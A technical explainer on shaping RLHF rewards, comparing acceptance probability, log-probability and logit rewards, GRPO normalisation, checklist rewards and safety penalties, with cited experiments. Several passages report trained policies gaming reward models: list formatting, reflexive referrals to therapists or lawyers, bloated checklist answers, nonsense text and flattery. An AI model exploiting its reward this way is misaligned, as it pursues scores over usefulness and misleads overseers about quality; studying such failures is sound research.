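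The image of 50 raters works when p measures differences in taste. But if p is 0.9 because the scorer can't see the billing record, 50 people who check the record will all reach the same verdict, so the chance that they all accept is still 0.9. Training with a weak penalty then pushes the model away from uncertain answers much more strongly than conditioning on acceptance would justify.

Using log p as the reward also requires an estimate of p. A single rater's verdict can replace p in training, but it can't be used to compute log p, because a rejection counts as 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Averaging a few verdicts first doesn't solve the problem, since four raters will all reject an answer with p = 0.3 about a quarter of the time.

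### The highest acceptance rate for a given distance

Training on p maximises E[p] − β · KL, where E[p] is the acceptance rate and KL is the distance from the starting policy. The trained policy therefore has the highest acceptance rate of any policy at the same distance, since one with a higher rate would also have a higher value of this expression. Varying β gives the policy with the highest acceptance rate at each distance.

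In the example, all three policies have a KL divergence of 0.20 if β is 0.40 for p, 1 for log p and 2.2 for the logit. Their acceptance rates are then 68.4%, 67.6% and 68.4%, respectively. The rates are close because none of the three answers is nearly certain to pass or fail.

If acceptable means beating a random response from the starting policy, picking the best of several responses comes close to the same limit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the best of n responses wins n/(n + 1) of the time, at a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting policy. With four responses, the win rate is 80% and the divergence is 0.64. For any n, the best possible policy at the same divergence wins less than one percentage point more often. A company that can afford four responses per customer may therefore gain little from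 training on this kind of p, apart from lower running costs.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the ideal policy for the same reward. They define a response's win rate as its rank among the starting policy's responses to the prompt. At β = 1, a top-ranked response becomes 1.58 times as likely and a bottom-ranked one 0.58 times as likely. Both multipliers are the same for every prompt, since half of the starting policy's responses always rank above its median. Training on a fixed written standard would instead change the policy most on prompts where its responses differ widely in p.

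### What happens at the top and bottom of the scale

The three rewards differ most when p is close to 0 or 1. The table shows how much training at β = 1 increases the probability of the better of two responses relative to the other.

| Change in p | Logit p | Log p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.99 to 0.999 | about 10 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| From 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 1.22 times |
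| From 0.01 to 0.02 | about 2 times | 2 times | 1.01 times |

The slopes of the rewards explain the pattern. If a response's raw score rises by a small amount, the logit rises by the same amount, log p rises by 1 − p times that amount, and p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. Well below the bar, log p therefore rises almost as fast as the raw score, while p is nearly flat. Well above the bar, both log p and p are nearly flat.

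The top row comes from Wang and colleagues, who doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such good responses apart. A weaker penalty widens the difference. At the weakest penalties in their helpfulness runs, the ideal policy would favour the 0.999 response over the 0.99 response by a factor of about 1.6 under log p, and by a factor of more than 100 billion under the raw score. In practice, each reward pushes the model towards its ideal policy, but training stops far short of it.

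That extra push increases the KL distance for very little benefit. Suppose the starting policy gives an answer with p = 0.5 half the time, one with p = 0.99 in 49% of cases, and one with p = 0.999 in 1%. Training on the logit at β = 1 raises the acceptance rate from 74.5% to 98.7% and makes the rare answer 17 times as common. Training on p at β = 0.1 also reaches 98.7%, but at a smaller KL distance (0.65 instead of 0.87), and makes the rare answer only about twice as common. If the rare answer scores 0.999 because it flatters the customer, training on the logit increases flattery much more than training on p does.

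When every answer to a question has a very low p, training on p hardly distinguishes them. The answers to a complicated dispute might all have a p between 0.001 and 0.02, even though some may be much closer to usable than others. Lowering β doesn't fix this, because it also magnifies the larger differences in p on ordinary questions. At β = 0.01, training would raise the probability of an answer with p = 0.02 relative to one with p = 0.01 by a factor of 2.7, but it would raise that of an answer with p = 0.9 relative to one with p = 0.5 by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

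Log p increases by the same amount when p rises from 0.01 to 0.02 as when it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so it still rewards small improvements on hard questions. But log p has no lower limit. It is −2.3 at p = 0.1, −6.9 at 0.001 and −13.8 at one in a million, so a few answers with tiny probabilities can dominate the average reward. Tiny probabilities are also the ones a scorer is least able to get right. If the scorer gives 0.001 to an answer whose true p is 0.05, the error is 3.9 on the log scale and 0.049 on the scale of p. A floor of 0.01 on p would keep log p from falling below −4.6, but all answers below the floor would then get the same reward.

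The choice of reward also affects where to set the bar. A company training on p needs a bar close to the quality of the policy's current answers, because p rises steeply only near the bar. With log p, the bar can be higher, because log p is steep everywhere below it.

A developer who mainly wants to put more effort into hard prompts can change how much each prompt counts. Matrenok and colleagues study training with rewards of 0 or 1, where the goal is for at least one of k responses to pass. They prove that ordinary training reaches the ideal policy for this goal if it multiplies each prompt's rewards by k(1 − q)^(k−1), where q is that ideal policy's acceptance rate on the prompt. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 when q is 0.1 and 0.004 when q is 0.9. The developer can calculate q in advance from the starting policy's acceptance rate, which Matrenok and colleagues estimated from 30 responses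 per prompt. This goal suits a company that will check several drafts before sending one. If the company sends the first draft instead, it would lose acceptable answers on the easy prompts that training neglected.

### Log p in practice

Wang and colleagues tested log p in 2024 with models that are small by current standards. They trained two 220-million-parameter reward models on comparisons of dialogue replies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a Google model that they had first trained on the preferred replies. They then ran 20,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at several penalty strengths. As before, the bars were the 85th percentile for helpfulness and a canned refusal for harmlessness.

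Two other models were used to evaluate the results. One was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Under this model, a reply won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting policy's replies for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a larger PaLM-2 model, which compared each reply with a random one from the starting policy, in both orders. By both measures, training on log p beat training on the raw score at every KL distance, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The PaLM-2 comparisons are stronger evidence, because the larger reward model may share the mistakes of the one used in training.

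The team also compared policies at about the same KL distance. The one trained on log p had fewer replies with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. The slopes predict this, since log p rewards improving bad replies much more than improving good ones.

Training on log p also produced fewer shortcuts, meaning habits that raise the reward model's score whether or not they improve the reply. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness score increasingly formatted their replies as lists. Those trained on the raw harmlessness score kept telling people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both habits were much less common after training on log p at similar distances.

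To get log p, we subtract the reference score from the raw score (centring) and then apply the log-sigmoid. When Wang and colleagues tried each step alone on the helpfulness task, centring made no difference, as expected under a KL penalty, and the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score. Without centring, the bar for an acceptable reply depends on the prompt offset. The reward is then flat on prompts where every reply scores far above the bar, and the log-sigmoid changes nothing on prompts where every reply scores far below it.

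In the experiments, log p with a sensible bar beat the raw score. But the experiments didn't test p itself or a raw score with a simple upper limit, so they can't separate the effect of using a probability from the effect of flattening high scores.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues trained on p and compared it with several alternatives. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares each output with ten random references for the same prompt and averages the results, as described earlier. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this average is the quantity that IPO maximises when its comparison responses come from the starting policy.

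In the main experiment, the researchers used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 examples. The reward model matched about 70% of held-out preferences. After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

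| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| p | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Raw score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log p, with the bar at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |

The policy trained on the raw score had stopped giving usable answers. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one such policy strung together technical and celestial words into text with almost no meaning. In a similar run on other data, a policy asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas described the beaches at length but gave no prices.

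Part of the difference comes from the penalty, which was 0.005 for the rewards in the table. At that strength, a one-point increase in raw score adds as much reward as raising p from 0 to 1. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate test improved the policy trained on raw scores, and so did a fixed ceiling on the reward. A well-tuned raw-score baseline would therefore have done much better than 0.1%.

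Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has little effect on the best checkpoint, the point in training when the win rate peaks. The method mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right time. The reward also levelled off while the win rate was high, which provides an easily obtained signal for when to stop. A company that already has staff check answers every few steps, and can go back to an earlier checkpoint, has less to gain from the method.

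The benefit also varied with the model and the algorithm. On a second dataset, of helpful dialogues, PPO training on the raw score collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but not for Qwen3-4B. With p as the reward, it collapsed for none of them. Differences were smaller under GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. Llama finished with a win rate of about 62% for p and 52% for the raw score, and Qwen with 81% for p and 84% for the raw score.

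Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 74% with Llama on this dataset, well above either reward under GRPO. GPT-5-nano judged these runs, and two of the researchers checked 200 of its judgements on policies trained on p with PPO. One researcher preferred the trained policy 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

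### Why the two studies disagree about log p

Wang and colleagues found that log p reduced exploitation of the reward model, but in Fu and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained on log p got worse as its reward rose. Both studies still found log p better than the raw score. Fu and colleagues' log p policy also beat the starting policy on MT-Bench and won 53.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the correction for length. Its answers were 73% longer than the starting policy's, while those of the policy trained on p were 34% longer, so wordiness explains much of the log p policy's poor performance.

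The penalty probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues chose penalties separately for each reward and compared policies at equal KL distances. Fu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005 for every reward, which is 4 to 28 times weaker than the penalties Wang and colleagues used for log p in their helpfulness runs.

Fu and colleagues also used different reference points for the two rewards. They measured log p from the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, but p from the scores of ordinary responses. Suppose the starting policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2, which puts the 85th percentile about 2.1 points above the average. For a response 4 points above average, p measured from an average response is 0.98, and its slope has fallen to 0.018. Log p measured from the higher reference point still has a slope of 0.13, about seven times as steep. Log p therefore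 gave the policy a stronger incentive to keep raising its scores long after p had flattened out.

These results don't show that p is generally better than log p as a training reward. Showing that would require comparing the two rewards using the same bar and penalties that lead to the same KL distance.

### How much of the gain comes from bounding

Min-max scaling gives the best clue to what helped in Fu and colleagues' experiment. It linearly maps the lowest score seen so far to 0 and the highest to 1, without using a bar or a probability. This alone raised the win rate from 0.1% to 67.0%, and p added less than four points. Dividing all rewards by 20 has the same effect on the ideal policy as making the penalty 20 times stronger, so min-max scaling may have worked mainly by restoring the balance between reward and penalty.

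Another method in the comparison clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, and its win rate was 0.0%. Its upper limit rises as the policy's scores rise, because the average rises with them. The upper limit on p stays fixed because the reference responses come from the starting policy.

The S-shape mattered more in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell under min-max scaling but stayed high under p. Min-max scaling is linear, so an extra point of raw score adds as much reward at the top of the range as at the bottom, and the policy still gains from exploiting errors in high scores. The result supports flattening the reward at high scores as well as limiting it.

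The reward's success is weaker evidence that it works because it is a probability. Fu and colleagues found that above about 0.8, p no longer tracked how often the judge preferred the response. The reward still worked in that range, apparently because the curve was nearly flat there. Centring also helped, but it both makes p a meaningful probability and puts the steep part of the curve where the policy starts, so either effect could explain the improvement.

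Fu and colleagues' explanation for the benefit is that the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict rewards, learns poorly when rewards are very large. They prove that if each step's reward is below 1 in absolute value, the variance of the total reward the critic must predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Their γ is 0.999, which makes this limit a million, too high to explain much of the benefit. The measured critic losses are better evidence because they were much steadier with p.

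The probability reading is still useful in practice because it indicates where the curve should be centred and how steep it should be. A developer who uses an arbitrary S-curve has to find both by trial and error. Neither study tested whether the accuracy of the probabilities itself matters, which would require training one model on a calibrated p and another on an equally steep curve with the wrong probabilities, then comparing them at equal KL distances.

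### How GRPO can undo the flattening

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each response in a prompt's group an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation can undo the flattening that p and log p provide, even with only two responses.

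| Values of p | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.99 | +0.0045 and −0.0045 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.4 and −0.4 | +1 and −1 |

After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the difference between two excellent answers counts as much as the difference between a good answer and a bad one. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. In that case, the logit, log p and p all become the same reward.

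In larger groups, some of the flattening remains. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the division cancels any multiplier shared by all the rewards for a prompt, but not a change in the shape of the curve. Suppose four responses have raw scores of 0, 2, 4.6 and 6.9, measured from the bar. With the raw score as the reward, the top two get advantages of 0.47 and 1.35. With p as the reward, they get 0.73 and 0.77, so the algorithm still treats them as nearly equal.

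A problem arises when all the responses are good. If the four scores are 4.6, 5.3, 6.0 and 6.9, every p is at least 0.99, but the advantages run from −1.57 to +1.06. The training updates are then about as large as for a prompt with a mix of good and bad answers, although there is almost no room to improve.

A pass/fail reward is much less vulnerable, because a group in which every response passes has no effect on training. If a group of up to 16 responses contains both passes and failures, the standard deviation is between 0.24 (*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, 2026) and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the size of the push by a factor of about two at most between such groups. When the rewards are probabilities, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero.

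*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same problem in a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 people had named the item. In one run, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained stably with the same kind of reward after the researchers added a length control, so the failure is a worst case, not the usual result.

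Noise makes the problem worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that when responses are almost equally good, most of the variation in their scores is error, and the division scales that error up to the size of a real difference in quality. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate of a model trained on Bradley-Terry scores from 48.7% to 52.6% and made its answers slightly more varied. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards.

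The division also changes what training maximises. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises 2 · arcsin(√q) on each prompt instead of the acceptance rate q. A small increase in q then raises the objective about five times as much at q = 0.99 as at q = 0.5. Neither the conditioning result for log p nor the highest-acceptance result for p holds exactly under this objective.

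This offers another explanation for why p helped less under GRPO in Fu and colleagues' study. They attribute it to the absence of a critic. But their version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation in groups of five, so no advantage could exceed 2, whatever the rewards. This division effectively bounded the raw score already, and it undid some of p's flattening. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

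The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Bay and Yearick show that with pass/fail rewards, this restores the plain acceptance rate as the objective. The same holds when p replaces the verdicts, because the expected reward is the same. A developer who wants rewards on a standard scale can divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps small differences small. If each prompt has its own multiplier, as in Matrenok and colleagues' method, the developer can apply it after the division so that the division doesn't cancel it.

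Skipping the division doesn't always improve results. In the recommendation study, dividing within each group helped a model with two billion parameters. In the simulated control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, dividing changed average scores by no more than 0.003 in all but one setting. It did worse in that setting because it gave starting points where the outcome hardly varied as much weight as those that offered the most to learn.

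Sampling the reference responses from the starting policy keeps the standard of comparison fixed, so the company can see the acceptance probability rise. Using the other responses in the group as references would save that sampling, but a policy compared with its own responses always averages 0.5. Gao, Shi and colleagues show that GRPO still reinforces the responses that beat the others. The policy may therefore improve, but the reward curve won't show it, because the references improve along with the policy.

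## Requiring several bars at once, and bars where rare failures are costly

So far the support company has treated "fit to send" as one event with one probability. But its staff check several things, such as whether the answer solves the problem and whether the refund terms are right. They also watch for a rare but very damaging failure, showing a customer somebody else's payment details. In the reward, strength on one bar should not offset failure on another, and the rare failure must carry substantial weight even though nearly every answer avoids it.

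### Adding logarithms requires every bar

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that a response clears each of n bars. If the verdicts are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability of clearing all of them is the product, and its logarithm is a sum:

P(all n bars | x,y) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

log P(all n bars | x,y) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Training on log p with β = 1 reproduces the mix of responses that pass a single bar, so training on the sum of log p over several bars reproduces the mix of responses that pass all of them. Wang and colleagues prove this for bars set by reference responses, where each term is log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref).

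The assumption concerns verdicts on one fixed response, so the rule still holds even though the assistant's most helpful responses may well be its least safe. The rule fails if learning that a particular response passed one bar would change our estimate of the probability that it passes another.

Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 0.9 chance of clearing each of two bars with one whose chances are 0.45 and 0.99. The last column of the table below shows how much training at β = 1 favours the balanced response.

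| Reward | Balanced (0.9, 0.9) | Lopsided (0.45, 0.99) | Balanced relative to lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 4.39 | 4.39 | 1 |
| Sum of probabilities | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.4 times |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.21 | −0.81 | 1.8 times |

The two responses have the same total logit because raising the probability of clearing one bar from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4, and lowering the other from 0.9 to 0.45 subtracts the same amount. But the balanced response clears both bars 81% of the time, while the lopsided one does so only 45% of the time.

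### Reference levels in place of weights

Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted sum of raw scores, whereas in a sum of log-probabilities the bars determine them. A small rise in a raw score raises log p by 1 − p times that amount, so each score's weight is the chance of failing its bar. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being helpful enough and a 0.9 chance of being harmless enough, a small gain in helpfulness counts four times as much as an equal gain in harmlessness. Raising the helpfulness bar by one point of raw score lowers the 0.6 to 0.36 and increases that ratio from four to more than six.

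To test the sum, Wang and colleagues reused the policy and the two reward models from their single-bar experiments. They trained the policy with PPO on prompts from the helpfulness data only, and separately picked the best of up to 191 samples from the starting policy. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores. They tried nine weights and kept the best, which was 0.5 on helpfulness for picking samples and 0.6 for training. They set both bars at the starting policy's median for picking samples, but raised the helpfulness bar to the 75th percentile for training to emphasize helpfulness more.

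A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both qualities. The sum of log-probabilities produced wins more often than the baseline at every distance from the starting policy. Its responses also tended to score similarly on the two qualities, while the baseline's were often strong on one and weak on the other. The advantage appeared even when the team only picked samples, and after light training, when a policy has little chance to exploit the reward model. This suggests that the advantage comes from requiring both qualities at once. At larger distances the baseline got worse with further training, so part of the gap there comes from flattening high scores.

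The test favoured the method because an output counted as a success only if it met every bar. The team also didn't compare the method with a sum of plain probabilities, which would have shown how much the logarithm adds.

### When the verdicts are related

Suppose an answer has a 0.95 chance of meeting each of ten criteria. If failures are independent, it meets all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If at most one criterion can fail at a time, the ten chances of failure add up to 0.50, so the probability of meeting all ten is 0.50. If the criteria always fail together, it is 0.95. The ten separate probabilities are compatible with any probability of meeting all ten from 0.50 to 0.95.

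Multiplying the probabilities of related verdicts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the amount, the date and the explanation in one answer all depend only on whether the billing record is right, which has a probability of 0.8. Another answer makes three unrelated claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being right. The product is 0.51 for the first answer and 0.73 for the second. The first product is too low because it counts the same doubt three times. The first answer is entirely right 80% of the time, so it is the better one.

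The company should therefore have staff record, for a sample of answers, whether each one meets every criterion. With 400 answers, the 95% interval for the joint pass rate is about five percentage points either way. If the average product is above or below that rate, Platt scaling with the product as input can correct it. This correction keeps the products in the same order, so it won't fix the reversed ranking. To fix the ranking, the scorer has to directly estimate the probability that an answer meets every criterion. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected suitable labels for this in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters considered 14 categories of harm and marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

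Some criteria matter only if another one holds. An explanation of how the refund date follows from the record deserves little credit if the record is misread. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep the usual weighted sum but discount a criterion when its prerequisite is doubtful. With a single prerequisite, the discounted probability is

q = p · ( p_pre + (1 − p_pre) · λ )

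where λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. With p = 0.9, p_pre = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the criterion counts as 0.40 instead of 0.9. Averaged over three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6, against 66.4 for the plain sum. A hard rule that removed the credit completely scored 64.0, below the plain sum. Lv and colleagues argue that hard rules are brittle when the judge makes mistakes, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite also wipes out the credit for everything that depends on it.

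### What a sum over a checklist teaches

In the usual checklist reward, described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how training a 4-billion-parameter model with this kind of reward on medical checklists affects its answers. It measures coverage, which is the model's score on detailed checklists like those used in training, and appropriateness, which is its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

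| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| The same, with groups rewritten and failure conditions added | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to just "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The incentive to write such answers was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. If all the criteria in a group must be met, naming one item adds almost nothing to the reward unless the other criteria are likely to be met too.

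Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Changing the combination rule recovered only about a third of the loss, and under all four rewards in the table the model scored well below its untrained level on appropriateness. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward. A language model judged the answers on both measures, although physicians had written the criteria for the second.

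The experiment doesn't show that all-or-nothing credit beats every softer rule. Giving partial credit within each group of criteria did about as well. Merging all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group gave the same appropriateness but less coverage, probably because about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses then had identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from those. Using the probability of passing the whole list as the reward would usually break such ties. In creative and practical writing, training on a sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so a sum isn't always harmful.

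*FACES* (2026) supports this with a smaller comparison, which ranked 1,829 candidate replies in emotional-support conversations by several rules. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter when replies were ranked by the average of five scores, but there were none when the ranking used the geometric mean, which gives the same order as the product. The 2.4% is only about 11 replies, and *FACES* did not train a model for this comparison.

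Multiplying probabilities also requires a judge that isn't very overconfident. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an average gap of 22 between a 7-billion-parameter judge's log-odds for responses that met a criterion and for responses that didn't. If the log-odds run from −11 to +11, the probabilities run from about 0.00002 to 0.99998. One mistaken "no" then lowers the sum of logarithms by 11, more than any other criterion can make up, so the company should calibrate each probability before taking its logarithm.

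The gap also varied between criteria, so criteria with equal weights had unequal influence on a sum of log-odds. Yet rescaling them to have equal influence, even using the true labels, reduced the share of candidate groups ranked in the correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%. Fan and colleagues got better results by clipping extreme scores. They defined the correct order by the number of criteria each response met, which suits a sum, so they did not test whether a sum or a product better identifies responses that meet every criterion.

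### Rare failures barely change p or log p

If a new version of the assistant avoids disclosing payment details 99.99% of the time instead of 99%, disclosures become a hundred times rarer. But p and log p each rise by only about 0.01, so both rewards are only slightly higher for the safer version, as they were for 0.999 over 0.99. The flattening that protects against exaggerated quality scores also means this improvement earns little extra reward.

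The logit does reflect the change, rising by 4.6. But it rises just as much when an answer's chance of having a pleasant tone goes from 99% to 99.99%. The two cases differ in how bad a failure would be, which can't be calculated from the probability alone.

If a helpful answer is worth 1 and a disclosure costs L on the same scale, the expected value of an answer is

reward = h − L · (1 − s)

where h is the probability that the answer is helpful and s the probability that it discloses nothing. At L = 1,000, going from 99% to 99.99% adds 9.9, more than helpfulness could ever add. This formula needs no independence assumption, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the events are related. If a helpful answer has no value once it discloses something, h should be the probability that it is both helpful and safe.

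Putting the weight on log s has almost the same effect, because log s is close to −(1 − s) when s is near 1. The weight has a natural interpretation here, although Wang and colleagues say that weights on log-probabilities lack a clear one. The sum log h + 1,000 · log s is the logarithm of h · s¹⁰⁰⁰, and s¹⁰⁰⁰ is the chance of no disclosure in 1,000 independent cases with this risk. That chance is about 0.00004 when s is 0.99 and 0.90 when s is 0.9999.

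To choose L, the company can ask how many helpful answers it would give up to prevent one disclosure. It also has to score a refusal, so that it can compare refusing with answering. If a refusal has an h of 0.10 and no risk of disclosure, an answer with an h of 0.90 is better only if its risk is below 0.08%.

### Knowing the risk accurately enough

A reward that multiplies the estimated risk by 1,000 also multiplies any error in the estimate. If the scorer understates an answer's risk by 0.1 percentage points, the reward is too high by 1, which is the full value of a helpful answer. Training would then favour answers whose risk the scorer underestimates.

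Labels give little help at this level. Suppose staff check 3,000 random answers and find no disclosures. The largest failure rate f that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 answers without a failure. Mistakes by the staff loosen the bound. If they overlook one disclosure in five, 3,000 clean checks support a limit of only about 0.125%.

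The company can learn more per label by looking where failures are likely, for example by writing prompts that try to extract other customers' details. The labelled answers will then contain far more failures than normal use does, so the scorer's probabilities need the base-rate correction described earlier. If half of the labelled answers disclosed something but only one in 1,000 does in practice, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 0.1%, and 90% becomes about 0.9%. The correction assumes that real failures look like the provoked ones. Targeted prompts reveal little about kinds of failure that nobody thought to provoke, so the bound from random answers is still the best available for those.

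Because the risk is very uncertain, the company should base the penalty on the upper end of the plausible range instead of the best estimate. An unfamiliar kind of answer would then have to be more helpful to get the same reward.

### A product, a price, a gate or a limit

The table applies three rules to four possible answers. The gate gives an answer its helpfulness score if its risk is at most 0.1%, and nothing otherwise.

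| Answer | Helpful | Risk of disclosure | Product | Help minus 1,000 × risk | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 1% | 0.89 | −9.1 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.01% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reckless | 0.95 | 40% | 0.57 | −399 | 0 |

The product is higher for the full answer than for the careful one, even though the full answer is a hundred times as likely to disclose something. A product suits bars whose failures are about equally bad because failing any one of them makes an answer unusable.

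The penalty and the gate both rank the careful answer first. The gate needs accurate estimates only near its 0.1% limit, but it treats the full and reckless answers as equally bad, so a policy that produces only those two gets no signal about which is closer to acceptable. The gate also gives no incentive to make an answer safer once it is just under the limit.

A penalty can cause trouble in GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If the four answers form one group, the reckless answer's −399 makes that deviation so large that the careful answer gets an advantage of 0.597 and the refusal 0.594. The model then learns to avoid recklessness but hardly learns to help. Flooring the reward at −2 restores the difference, with advantages of 1.23 and 0.74. The full and reckless answers then tie, as they do under the gate, but they score well below the refusal, whereas the gate puts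 them only slightly below it.

A constraint limits the policy's average risk but not the risk of individual answers. With a limit of 0.1%, and ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy here would give the full answer one time in 11 and the careful one otherwise. A penalty of about 10 units of helpfulness per unit of risk would produce the same policy, since the full answer adds 0.10 in helpfulness and 0.0099 in risk. But the company considers a disclosure as bad as losing 1,000 helpful answers, so the limit is far too loose by its own standards. Every limit implies such a penalty, and calculating it is a useful check on a limit that someone chose because it sounded strict.

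### Two designs from 2023

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a reward that switches between a safety score and a helpfulness score. The reward was the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but they included only 55% of the unsafe responses. The other 45% would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone if their prompts were untagged.

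The switch also makes the reward jump. If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward is 0.9 when its safety score is 0.16 but 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14. The developers then applied the logit and standardised the results, so the final reward was no longer bounded.

Dai and colleagues used a constraint instead. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The cost model learned from comparisons of which response was more harmful and from the yes/no safety labels, which set its zero point at the boundary between safe and unsafe. The zero point works like a reference response exactly on that boundary, but nobody has to write one. A cost C therefore corresponds to a probability σ(−C) that the response is safe.

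Safe RLHF limited the average cost of responses because requiring every response to have a cost below zero was too hard to enforce in training. The weight on cost rose during training when the average was above the limit and fell when it was below. Seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. After three rounds, the share of responses to the test prompts that human raters called harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also added new labels, and the later rounds added new adversarial prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

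When an unbounded cost is averaged, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint is met, although the second response is unsafe. The researchers started with a model that already met the average limit, though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. Counting only costs above zero, so that very safe responses could not offset unsafe ones, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

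Probabilities would also have exposed the problem, because costs of −10 and 5 correspond to safety probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.007, which average about 0.50. A limit on the average probability of failure can't be met by making safe answers even safer. But it can still be met when failures are concentrated on a few prompts, and it counts a mild failure the same as a catastrophic one. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses severity by comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, so that rare, very high costs count.

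### What recent systems do

In training GPT-5, OpenAI used a reward that multiplies two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward for safety-related prompts as helpfulness times safety, each between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor one. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative earns some helpfulness, so the model can get more reward that way than by refusing flatly.

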